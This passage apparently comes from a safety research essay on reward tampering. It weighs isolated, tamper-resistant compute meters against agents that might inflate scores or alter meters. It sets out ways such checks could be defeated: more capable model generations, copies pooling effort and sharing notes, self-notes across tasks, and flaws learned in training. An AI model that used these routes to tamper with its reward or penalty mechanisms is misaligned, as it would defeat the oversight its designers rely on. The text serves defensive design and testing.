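Everitt and colleagues discuss isolating or encrypting the process that produces an agent's reward, but they think a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most such defences. They prefer designs that give the agent no instrumental goal to tamper, because the arguments for those designs hold at any level of capability if their assumptions are true.

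They are pessimistic partly because any non-trivial real-world task needs a highly complex mechanism to decide whether the agent has completed it, and the agent may inappropriately influence that mechanism. This concern applies less to a compute meter, because measuring time or electricity is much simpler than judging whether a report is good. An engineer can put a simple meter behind a one-way connection and test it thoroughly. The task score would still be exposed to tampering, so an agent that can't lower its penalty might inflate its score instead.

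A defender of isolation can also reply that a meter only has to resist tampering until the task ends. Suppose a machine switches itself off after 60 units of computation, and altering its meter takes at least 960. The agent runs out of computation before it can alter the meter. In the terms defined above, the meter is tamper-resistant to level 960 and, for an agent limited to 60 units, tamper-proof.

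The reply is sound for one agent on one task, but the margin shrinks as agents improve. If each new generation needs half as much computation to find the same flaw, the 960 units fall to 60 after four generations. The designer would have to repeat the tests for every new model and strengthen the meter in time. This is close to what Everitt and colleagues mean when they doubt that isolation scales.

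Agents can also combine their efforts. Sixteen copies that each use 60 units on the problem and share their notes use 960 in total, as does one agent that leaves itself notes over 16 tasks. Limiting each run is therefore not enough. The designer also has to wipe the machine after each task and prevent the copies from communicating. But wiping the machine won't remove what the agent learned in training. If the agent already knows the flaw, from a published report or from an earlier machine with the same timer, exploiting it may take almost no computation. This is a realistic worry because Zhong and colleagues found the same kinds of exploit on many different tasks.

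The figure of 960 is hard to obtain because testing can show only what the least demanding known attack requires, and an unknown one may require less. Zhong and colleagues' loop suggests building in a margin by giving the testers more than the agent will have. On KernelBench, checks that a weaker model had repaired withstood replayed attacks from stronger ones, largely because the weaker model could read the source code. A designer could likewise give testers the meter's full design, administrator rights and ten times the agent's budget, and deploy the agent only if the testers fail to tamper with the meter.
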